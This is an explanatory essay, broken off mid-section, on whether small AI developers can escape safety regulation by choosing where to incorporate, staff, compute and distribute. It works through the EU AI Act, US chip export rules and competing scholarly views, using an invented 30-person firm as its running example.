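# Jurisdictional arbitrage by small AI developers and what it means for safety regulation

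## What jurisdictional arbitrage is and how a country's law attaches to an AI developer

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to locate a company, its staff, its computers or its product so that a lighter set of laws applies. The practice is old in tax and finance. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to write safety rules that require developers to test their models, report incidents, secure models against theft and publish safety frameworks. These duties differ from place to place. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents from the European Union, US states, China, Japan and South Korea, so a company seeking lighter rules has many differences to exploit.

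Some writers expect AI companies to exploit differences between countries' laws. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala recalls merchants who escaped a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, and warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might likewise move their work. Marwala gives no example of an AI company that has done so. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares the practice to offshore finance.

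The worry is greatest for small developers, meaning companies or groups that train, modify or release AI models but fall below the revenue or computing thresholds of most frontier-AI laws. Quillback, an invented example, has 30 employees. Its parent company is registered in Delaware, as many American companies are, and a subsidiary in Singapore signs its contracts. Its engineers live in the United States, Singapore and India, and its two founders divide their time between San Francisco and Singapore. Quillback trains a language model on chips it rents in a Malaysian data centre. It posts the model on a public hosting site, where anyone can download it, and also sells access to it over the internet. It has users in the European Union but no office there.

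Each of these choices has an ordinary business reason, and each puts part of the company under a different government's jurisdiction. Which of them, if any, lets the company avoid a safety rule?

### What counts as arbitrage

Legal scholars treat jurisdictional arbitrage as one branch of regulatory arbitrage. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) collects definitions of regulatory arbitrage that all involve deliberately designing an activity to obtain a particular legal treatment. In a standard example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, a company would otherwise incorporate in Delaware, where the law makes it cheaper for shareholders to control managers, but it incorporates in Bermuda to save tax without changing its business. Facebook made a comparable move before the EU's data protection law took effect. It rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, under less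 strict privacy law, took over responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office, without those users having to move.

Pollman distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage from categorical arbitrage, in which a company stays where it is and changes the legal category of what it does. For instance, a firm might add a human reviewer with little real influence to its software, then argue that the product no longer counts as an AI system. Quillback could try that too, but the tactic doesn't depend on differences between countries' laws.

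Evasion is unlawful. Quillback would be evading export law if it lied to a chip supplier about who was going to use the chips. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for the grey area between evasion and lawful planning. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the idea to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its purpose and leaves the company better off than compliance would. By their figures, compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to avoid the duties without openly breaking them. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act by 2025, and they support many of their scenarios with precedents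 from other fields.

Arbitrage differs from ordinary relocation in its motive. Quillback is cutting costs if it rents in Malaysia because the price is good, but the same contract is arbitrage if the aim is to avoid a duty to test its model. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason a company had, and it can have both.

If Quillback instead withdrew from the European market, by taking down its files and blocking European customers, the EU's rules would largely stop applying to it. Europeans would lose the product, a result the rules allow for. The rules' reach is less certain when a company claims to have withdrawn but keeps the benefits. Yew and colleagues describe a firm that runs its model outside the EU and passes the output to human staff who are also outside it, but whose decisions affect people in the EU. The firm could argue that Europeans receive a human decision and that nobody uses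 the model's output in the Union.

Lastly, a company may be exempt. If a law covers only developers above a certain revenue and Quillback earns less than that, it is not evading the law, and moving its headquarters would not change whether the law applies to it.

### What a model developer needs

To make a language model, a developer needs people, money, data, chips and a way to distribute the result, and a small company can now assemble all five. The nearest real counterpart to Quillback is Arcee AI, an American start-up that VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* described as a 30-person lab. *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an Interconnects interview with the company's leaders, puts the total cost of making four models in six months at $20 million, covering computing, salaries, data, storage and operations.

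Arcee relied on outside partners to build its largest model, which has 400 billion parameters. The company had previously used 64 chips to adapt models to customers' needs, but this model needed 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview* names one partner for data and another for computing, and staff of all three firms signed the technical report. This division of labour lets a small developer spread across borders, because its chips, data work and engineers can be in different countries. But access to chips can still constrain the developer. Arcee's chief technology officer said that getting the large cluster took quite a while, and the company planned its other work around the date when the cluster would become available.

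Developers distribute models in two main ways, and the difference matters for almost every rule discussed below. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to turn an input into an output. Under hosted access, the file stays on servers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, block a country, repair a fault for everyone at once or shut the service down.

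An open-weight release lets the public download the model's weights. People run the model on their own machines, retrain it and share copies. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. It also cannot see how people use the model, so any safeguard that depends on the developer monitoring requests no longer works.

Companies have commercial reasons, unrelated to safety law, to release model weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations want models they can audit, host and adapt in their own environments, and that business customers often need clarity about data sources, licences and which jurisdiction controls the system. So some customers ask for the weights in order to comply with their own regulators' rules.

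### The connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that brings someone under a country's law. Seven are relevant to Quillback, and some are much easier than others for a company of its size to change.

Incorporation, the place where a company is legally registered, is among the easiest to alter. Quillback could put a new parent company above the Delaware one for the price of some legal work and its investors' consent. That consent may be the harder part, since Pollman stresses that laws come bundled with access to capital, talent and a brand. For AI safety the change would achieve little. Place of registration settles matters such as shareholders' rights, whereas the EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever that provider sits. (A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products.)

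Establishment means a lasting business presence, such as an office or a subsidiary. The Singapore subsidiary gives that country's authorities a local company to inspect or fine. A small firm can open or close an establishment without much difficulty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains that a provider with no establishment in the EU has an extra duty. Before placing its model on the market there, it must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU who answers to regulators. Providers of some free and open-source models are exempt.

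Staff are harder to move. A government can question, fine or arrest a person on its territory wherever the company is registered, and its employment law usually covers that person too. Quillback can hire its next engineer anywhere, but persuading its current engineers to emigrate is harder. Pollman lists the workforce and the executives' comfort among the things that keep companies where they are.

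Quillback rents its chips, so their location looks easy to change. It could serve customers from another data centre after signing another contract, though finding a cluster large enough for training takes longer, as Arcee learned. Because the chips are in Malaysia, Quillback's supplier is subject to Malaysian law and, since 19 November 2026, to a US licensing rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in the United States.

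Putting servers abroad is less effective for avoiding rules that protect users. In a case Yew and colleagues describe, Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law could not apply to processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. The EU AI Act mostly does not cover research and development before a model's release, so where a model like Quillback's was trained makes little difference under the Act. Copyright may be an exception. Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret the EU's restrictions on training data as binding anyone who wants to sell in the Union, wherever the data comes from, but Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training done outside the EU.

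Market-access rules depend on where users are and bind anyone who supplies a country's market. The paper *AI regulation* models how governments arrive at such rules. In this model, a government regulates conduct at home, companies either adapt or turn to arbitrage, and the government then accepts the arbitrage or extends its rules across borders. The EU has extended its rules through the AI Act, which covers everyone who places a model on the EU market and also applies to providers abroad when people in the EU use their system's output.

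How much control a developer has over this factor depends on how it releases its model. Quillback can block European customers from its paid service if it is willing to lose the revenue, but it cannot keep Europeans from using files that anyone may copy. A licence could forbid use in the EU, but nothing in the files would enforce that term. The European Commission counts both downloads and APIs as ways of placing a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields lists a public hub or repository among the Commission's examples and adds that a commercial release counts even when it is free. On that reading, Quillback entered the EU market when it uploaded its model.

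A company's headquarters are where its leaders run it, and ultimate control belongs to whoever is at the top of its ownership chain. US chip rules depend heavily on both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, needs a licence even if the company itself is located elsewhere. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by using a Singapore subsidiary. To change this factor, founders would have to move or sell control, which few will do lightly. Quillback would like to use the US exception for chips in Malaysia, but it is unclear where its headquarters are, because its Delaware certificate does not show this and its founders are in two cities.

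Ownership may come to matter more. A US rule would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but the government has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

A small developer can do least about the origin of its technology. American export controls can apply to an item abroad because the item, or the technology behind it, came from the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the November rule's controls on data centres serving Chinese companies apply worldwide, and that a covered American part stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign product. Quillback could avoid this only by finding chips with no American technology in them. The same rule abolished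 a control category for AI model weights that the government had introduced in January 2025 but never enforced. Origin therefore affects Quillback's chips more directly than its model file. It may still constrain larger firms. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use existing export controls to stop a leading developer from relocating.

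### Which rules reach Quillback

Put together, the company's position looks like this.

| Kind of rule | Connecting factor | Does it attach to Quillback? | Can Quillback change the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Incorporation | Yes: Delaware for the parent, Singapore for the subsidiary | Easily, with investors' consent |
| Local business and employment law | Establishment, staff | Yes, in the United States, Singapore and India | The offices easily, the people slowly |
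| EU AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Location of users | Yes, through both the download and the paid service | It can block the service; it cannot recall downloaded copies |
| EU duty to appoint an authorised representative | Location of users, together with no EU establishment | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | By opening an EU office or meeting the exemption |
| US licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia | Location of chips, origin of technology, headquarters | Indirectly: the duty falls on the exporter, and Quillback's supply depends on it | By renting elsewhere, or by settling clearly in the United States |
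| US licence for chips or large-scale computing supplied to Chinese companies | Headquarters and ultimate control, origin of technology | No | Only a change of control would bring it in |
| Frontier-AI laws with a size threshold | Various, but size comes first | No, wherever it sits | Growth would bring it in |

According to the European Commission, the open-source exemption in the fourth row frees a provider from appointing a representative and from preparing two sets of technical documentation, but the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Quillback's model was trained with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk and withdraws the exemption. The exemption also requires a free licence without monetisation, and the paid service that runs alongside the free download might raise a question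 about whether Quillback meets that condition.

Registration and offices, which Quillback could change most cheaply, mainly decide which company and employment law applies to it. Its European duties depend on where its users are, and its American ones depend on chips, control and origin, so reincorporating elsewhere would change neither. But the table shows only where each rule attaches in law. To collect a fine, a regulator needs someone within reach who has money, staff or a business to lose, and in the European Union Quillback has only customers.

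## Three views: rules will be evaded, rules will hold, competition between jurisdictions is useful

Writers disagree about how much a company like Quillback can gain from this gap between the law and its enforcement. Some expect AI developers to escape national rules, as the owners of money have done. Others think the rules that matter will still apply to developers who move abroad, or that the biggest developers could not leave. An older tradition in economics and company law treats the freedom to leave as a useful check on bad government. Most of these writers had large companies in mind, and parts of their arguments are weaker or fail for a firm of 30 people.

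### AI will go offshore, as money did

*Offshore* (2023), by Brian Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst for New York State, starts with how the very rich hide what they own. It describes an oligarch with a trust in Liechtenstein. The trust owns a company in Jersey, which controls shell companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a Miami apartment. Each country's authorities can reach only one layer.

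Nussbaum then applies the same structure to AI. A firm wants to use a text model with no safeguards to produce misinformation about a neighbouring country's election and sell it to one of the parties. The law at home may forbid this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, runs everything in a rented Brazilian data centre and passes the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

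Nussbaum argues that AI suits jurisdictional arbitrage because it resembles money. Both cross borders almost instantly, both are hard for investigators to find or seize abroad, and a case usually needs several governments to cooperate. Ships are huge and easy to track, yet many owners register them in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. Nussbaum reasons that if this is possible with ships, it is easier with software. Panama and Liberia profit from the business, so they have a strong incentive to remain havens, jurisdictions that offer light rules to attract companies from elsewhere.

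Nussbaum expects enough AI companies to behave this way to seriously undermine the rules, though not all of them. In 2023 the most capable systems belonged to large companies with reputations to protect, but Nussbaum expected models to become smaller and cheaper and to reach organisations with less to lose. That forecast has held up so far, since a company as small as Arcee can now train a model with 400 billion parameters.

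The essay has weaker evidence that anyone has done it. Its closest AI example is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, but a company that withdraws gives up the market instead of escaping the rule. The essay's hypothetical election firm is also a deliberate wrongdoer. A developer that only wants to skip a testing duty would find it awkward to explain a chain of shell companies to the ordinary customers and investors it wants to keep.

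In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game in which governments and companies move in turn. A government first decides whether to regulate AI. It may decline because it sees little harm, expects enforcement to cost too much or has fallen under the industry's influence, and the game then ends with no local regulation. If the government does regulate, companies choose between complying and evading. They tend to comply when evasion would cost more or when they fear tougher rules later. If they comply, they adapt their products to local law and the game ends.

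When companies evade a rule, the government can then escalate, for example by extending its law across borders, or tolerate the evasion. Toleration leads to partial evasion, in which some companies obey while others keep selling competing products that break the rules. The last possible outcome is market withdrawal, in which a company responds to escalation by leaving, as Lancieri and colleagues say Google and Meta did in China to avoid its censorship laws.

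Regulators and companies each anticipate the other's next move, so compliance depends heavily on whether companies believe the threat of escalation. Suppose the European Commission learned that Quillback had never published the required summary of its training data. Pursuing a 30-person company with no assets in the EU would take effort and achieve little, and Quillback can work that out. The same threat is believable to a company with a Dublin office and billions in European sales. This implies more evasion among small developers than large ones, though a government may be right to tolerate some of it if small developers' models do less harm.

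The situation is more complicated when many countries are involved, because governments also compete for AI companies and investment. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results.

| Global outcome | What governments do | Example from Lancieri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Each regulates at home and accepts some arbitrage to avoid conflict | Stricter consumer protection in the EU, looser rules in the United States |
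| International harmonisation | They narrow their differences through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rule-making | Merger review, through the OECD and the International Competition Network |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market sets a strict rule, and companies apply it worldwide | Apple's global switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
| Global fragmentation | Each insists on its own regime whatever the cost, so companies build separate products or leave | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

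Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to fragmentation, in which countries guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate when it benefits them. They also interpret President Trump's rescission of several AI safety measures by executive order in January 2025 as a possible invitation to companies to move their operations to the United States. A company that accepted would get lighter rules and keep its access to chips, investors and customers, which a small island haven such as Bermuda could not offer.

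Developers have used the danger of arbitrage as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), collects several such warnings. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too heavy. The British trade body Tech Nation told a parliamentary committee that 43% of the UK founders in its survey were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, though its evidence focused on capital and talent.

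OpenAI (2024) gave the same warning about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. It wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

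By March 2025 OpenAI was using the idea differently. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages. He argued that American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so strict state laws help Chinese rivals. Abiri cites this letter as a warning that development will migrate to places with little oversight, but Lehane was describing an advantage for competitors who were already abroad. OpenAI proposed a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models.

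OpenAI stood to gain from weaker rules in each of these cases, and a warning about departures is easy to make. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this warning a "tired argument" because the bill would have applied to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever its headquarters were.

### Developers cannot escape the rules that matter

Wiener was describing a market-access rule. Such rules can spread far beyond the market that adopted them, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in 1995. His example was the state's car emission standards. Congress raised national standards to match them in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the European equivalent in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), and Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* applied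 Bradford's theory to AI.

A strict rule can spread because other governments copy it, as they did with car emissions. It can also spread without new laws, when companies find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to make two. People across the United States see California's cancer warnings on products because manufacturers would rather label everything than guess which items will end up in California.

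Bradford sets five conditions for this to happen:

- The market must be large enough, compared with the alternatives, that companies would rather obey than lose it.
- The regulator must have the capacity to detect violations and punish them, with heavy fines or exclusion from the market.
- Lawmakers, and usually the public, must want stringent standards in the first place.
- The target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that nobody can escape the rule by moving the regulated thing elsewhere.
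- The product must be non-divisible, meaning that splitting it into a compliant version for one market and a looser version for the rest would cost more than complying everywhere.

Josephson's examples of elastic targets include money and ships, the same two that Nussbaum relies on. They agree about these cases but disagree about the connecting factor, the link to a jurisdiction that makes its rule apply. AI is much like a ship if the rule depends on registration or server location, but a rule that depends on where users are is inelastic, because users in California stay there.

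That point holds for a developer of any size, but the conditions about market size and regulatory capacity apply less well to small developers. The threat of losing a market matters to a company in proportion to what it earns there, and Quillback earns nothing from its free downloads in Europe. Bradford concedes that the EU has little leverage where access to its market is not at stake. A regulator with few investigators will also probably investigate the largest companies first.

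A large company can afford to hold a product back from one region. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, and this is one reason they doubt that the Brussels effect will shape AI in the near term. But a small developer that publishes a single set of weights has no separate regional versions, so if it changes the model to satisfy European law, everyone who downloads it gets the changed model.

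Josephson gave a Californian rule on models trained on residents' personal data about an 80% chance of spreading, because developers cannot reliably filter Californians out of text gathered from the whole internet. Rules modelled on the EU's proposed AI Act got about the same odds. A rule that applied above a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) got only about 20%. Josephson saw little public appetite for such a rule, and thought developers might offer a less-trained snapshot of the model where it applied. These odds are one person's judgments and predate the final AI Act. The EU has since shown that appetite by adopting a compute threshold above which it presumes a model poses systemic risk.

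Critics of state regulation agree that such rules have effects beyond the state, and object to them for that reason. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that local AI mandates with effects outside the state undermine interstate commerce. Courts may strike down a state law if its burden on that commerce far outweighs its local benefits, but Thierer wanted Congress to act without waiting for them. If Congress or the courts blocked such laws, California would have less influence over AI developers elsewhere, however large its market was.

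Another argument that developers are stuck is that their home government would obstruct their departure. In February 2026 Anders Woodruff, writing for Redwood Research, argued that an American frontier company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country to free itself from the US government. Woodruff expects the government to block or spoil the move at each point.

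Moving a controlled chip out of the United States counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it, and the president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress. A company that left its chips behind and tried to buy new ones abroad would have little more success, because the government could threaten to cut off chip manufacturers' access to American equipment and software.

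Woodruff argues that the government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop a company from moving its money and intellectual property abroad. The Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if the president identifies an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such a transaction. International banks that want to do business in the United States would avoid the company, making it hard even to pay salaries. The government could also forbid the transfer of model weights. A company that smuggled them out would risk discovery, because a very capable model would appear abroad without a long training run to explain it.

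Individual employees could leave, but a company could hardly move hundreds or thousands of people in secret. Woodruff also expects the government to want to stop the move. The White House has called AI dominance a national security imperative, and a frontier company's exit would be as shocking as the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Woodruff concludes that developers can no longer use the threat of relocation to bargain against regulation.

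The legal powers apply to a company of any size, but most of the other obstacles depend on scale:

- **Chips.** Smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Arcee trained its largest model on 2,048 chips, and a company that rents, like Quillback, has no chips to take out at all.
- **Staff.** Thirty engineers who take jobs abroad would attract no attention.
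- **Political will.** A president has much less reason to use emergency powers against a small firm. Governments do sometimes take an interest, as China did when it reviewed the sale to Meta of Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore.
- **Money.** This obstacle is probably the one a small company feels most, because it lives on investment. One of Woodruff's readers cited figures from the data firm Crunchbase that put venture investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

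Readers who replied to Redwood Research on the forum LessWrong found other gaps. One pointed out that model weights did not seem to be under export control and that a company could move its headquarters to Europe while renting data centres in America. Another observed that Mistral, a French developer with many former Meta and Google DeepMind employees, already recruits from American labs without objection from the US government. Woodruff answered that staff can leave but cannot take the intellectual property, the money or enough chips, and that a mass departure would provoke a reaction that a few departures do not.

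Renting American chips would also leave a company exposed to American pressure, as Woodruff says. But that may not matter to a company that just wants to avoid a safety rule, since it only needs to be outside the law that imposes the rule. And a government doesn't regulate its developers merely by keeping them in the country.

Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. That belief rests partly on the premise that rules slow developers enough to matter, and Abiri gathers evidence against this premise from several fields. If safety rules burden developers little, few will move to another jurisdiction to avoid them.

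China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though many American critics of regulation describe it as free of such burdens. The regulator's security assessment held back ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for about six months. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system, partly by setting fixed deadlines. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which new firms test products under supervision, and firms that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside it. Abiri, following Bradford, blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on its capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

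Most of this evidence relies on analogy. Stronger firms are more likely to complete a sandbox, so the investment figure may reflect their strength more than the effect of supervision. Faster drug review shows that a regulator can shorten a delay, but not that the delay did little harm. The Chinese example is the closest to AI safety rules, and the first company to complete that process waited half a year.

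Abiri's argument is also weakest for small companies, as one of his own examples suggests. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, was aimed at Wall Street, but 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many dropped mortgage products and credit lines.

The relative cost of safety testing depends on a developer's size. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, puts safety testing at about $25 million and training GPT-6, then a future model, at an expected $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing adds at most a tenth of one per cent. Arcee spent $20 million on four models, including salaries, so the same testing would more than double its costs. A sensible law would not require that much of a small developer, and most frontier-AI laws require nothing of one.

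Abiri's opponents reply that compliance burdens even the largest companies. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that leading Western firms divert engineers and capital into compliance while state-backed Chinese competitors carry no comparable burden at home. But ITIF's main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the biggest platforms, and the ERNIE episode is hard to reconcile with the claim about China. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, objects more broadly to the hundreds of AI bills that American states and cities have proposed, because money and effort spent on compliance can't be used for anything else. That is a fair objection to many overlapping laws, though it doesn't establish that any single safety duty is burdensome enough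 to make a company move.

### Competition between jurisdictions is useful

People who hold the first two views agree that arbitrage is a problem but disagree about how much of it to expect. Some economists and lawyers would question whether it is a problem.

Their starting point is *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) by the economist Charles Tiebout. Economists at the time doubted that a government could find out how much people valued public services, since anyone who said they wanted them might get a larger tax bill. Tiebout answered that people show what they want by moving. If many towns offer different mixes of taxes and services, people will settle in the one that suits them, and a town that charges a lot for poor services will lose residents.

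The theory favours many AI regimes over one. A country that demanded a year of paperwork and caught no dangerous models would lose developers, which would give it a reason to repair its procedure. Other countries could learn from the result. In 1932 US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis praised the American states for this, writing that a state could act as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

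The best-studied example is American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and many choose Delaware. William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted them by favouring managers over shareholders. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the fullest case for the opposite view in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993). She argued that if Delaware's law cheated shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers would pay more to raise capital. She cited studies showing that share prices generally did not fall when companies moved to Delaware, and some found that they rose. Delaware also depends on company fees, so it has a strong reason to keep its law in good order.

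Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* puts franchise taxes at about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that dependence is now being tested. Since 2022, a company has needed approval from only a simple majority of its shareholders to reincorporate elsewhere, rather than from all of them. Tesla and SpaceX have since moved to Texas, and Dropbox and Pershing Square Capital to Nevada.

Inference Magazine expects AI to give companies more freedom to choose where they operate. Today, headquarters, managers and staff tie a company to a place. As AI agents do more of the work, more of a company's labour could move from one data centre to another, and companies would choose locations for their computing capacity, cheap electricity and favourable rules. The magazine concludes that Europe will have to compete harder, but it warns that wherever companies have this much choice, governments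 end up in a "race to the bottom".

The chief objection to the competitive view is that AI may not meet one of Tiebout's own assumptions. He assumed that people could move freely and knew what each town offered, and that one town's services neither helped nor harmed its neighbours. Brandeis's praise also assumes that neighbours are not harmed. Safety rules for AI exist largely because the harm may fall elsewhere. If a developer in a lax country publishes a model that helps people attack computer networks, the victims may live anywhere, and none of them chose that country's rules.

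Romano's mechanism has a similar limit. Share prices can discourage a company from choosing bad law when its shareholders bear the losses, but people harmed by an unsafe model may own no shares. The evidence from Delaware also concerns company law, which, unlike the EU AI Act, applies according to where a company is incorporated.

Defenders of competition are still right that a mistaken rule is harder to notice and undo when it binds the whole world than when it binds a single country, and governments know little about how to make AI safe. Lancieri and colleagues accept that a patchwork of local regimes can work well where compliance is cheap and economies of scale are small. Economies of scale are large in training large models, but may be smaller in adapting a model that somebody else has trained.

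One proposal tries to keep the competition and remove the harm to outsiders. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, and *Regulatory Markets* (2026) both suggest that governments license private regulators, which would compete under government rules. Developers could choose how they are supervised, but not how safe they have to be. The proposal would not help with a developer that had already moved out of a government's reach.

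Few companies that complain about AI laws think competition between jurisdictions is useful. OpenAI and Thierer both asked Congress to replace state rules with national ones, which would stop states from experimenting with different approaches.

### Where the views part

These arguments rest on disagreements about fact, some of which AI cases can now test. The most basic disagreement is whether developers move for lighter rules at all. Nussbaum expects enough of them to do so, while Abiri thinks well-designed rules give them little reason to. Threats to leave cannot settle this, nor can moves that companies made for chips, customers or investors.

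A small developer that falls below the size thresholds in the safety laws, as Quillback does, may have no reason to move. If most small developers are in that position, the argument between Nussbaum and Bradford has little to do with them, and the better question is whether lawmakers set the thresholds in the right place.

Where a rule does apply, the dispute is over whether a developer with no presence in the country will comply. Under Bradford's theory, such a developer has a motive to comply because it fears losing a valuable market. The game-theoretic model by Lancieri and colleagues suggests that this motive fails when the developer earns little in the country and the government does not think the developer is worth pursuing.

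Woodruff's argument relies heavily on chips. A frontier company needs an enormous number of them, and American law still applies to the chips when they are abroad. For small developers, it matters more whether rules on chips and data centres also apply to a customer who rents a few thousand chips from somebody else.

The remaining disagreement is about whether home governments would stop companies from leaving. Woodruff is confident that the United States would stop a frontier company, but says much less about whether any government would try to stop a small one. The answer also affects the case for competition between jurisdictions, because if governments let only unimportant companies leave, the threat of departure will do little to improve their rules.

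## Whether AI companies move to escape safety rules

Nussbaum and Abiri disagree over whether developers move for lighter rules. The question is hard to settle because companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a location. The usual locations have ordinary explanations, most of which predate any AI safety law.

### Where start-ups put things, and why

Start-ups tend to incorporate where their investors prefer. American venture capital funds know Delaware law and have standard contracts for it, so a foreign start-up that wants their money often places a Delaware company above its existing one, which lawyers call a "flip". Y Combinator, an American programme that funds very young companies, invests only if the parent company is in one of a few approved countries, including the United States, Singapore and the Cayman Islands. Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models,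 built its team in Freiburg, Germany, but licenses its models through an American corporation. The EU AI Act still applies to it because Europeans use its models.

Where AI companies hire depends on pay, founders' home towns and visas. An engineer in Warsaw or Bangalore costs much less than one in San Francisco. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has Polish founders, an American parent company and a research office in Warsaw. In September 2025 the American government gave companies another reason to hire abroad by putting a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Tax law encourages hiring in the United States, because an American company can deduct the cost of research at home immediately but must spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years.

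Companies put chips where there is electricity, land and a supplier willing to sell. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, mainly because they used so much power, and builders turned to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. That rule pushed computing across a border, but it was about energy rather than AI safety.

Singapore attracts companies with its banks, investors and access to customers who might hesitate to buy from a Chinese supplier. The best-known AI example is Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that moved there in 2025. Singapore has relied mostly on voluntary guidance for AI, so a company that moves there for customers also gets lighter rules, even if they weren't a reason for the move.

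The best figures on relocation cover successful start-ups in general. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted 147 companies founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion. Forty of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The European Commission proposed the AI Act only in April 2021, and it became law in 2024, so AI safety rules can explain few if any of these moves. Draghi mainly blamed Europe's shortage of capital for growing companies, though he also criticised the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, as a burden on young firms. His count ends too early to show whether the Act has since led more companies to leave.

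In the United States, the companies that have recently left Delaware for Texas and Nevada changed only their registration, and they did so because of company law. Tesla, for example, moved after a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Inference Magazine notes that even firms that can choose among many legal homes want to list on the New York Stock Exchange and need to do business in the major economies.

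### Intentions and moves

Surveys give more direct evidence of motive because they ask founders. In 2022 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU about the draft Act. Half expected it to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% (about 18 companies) were considering either leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The question did not separate these two very different responses. The start-ups were also judging a draft that lawmakers changed substantially before passing it.

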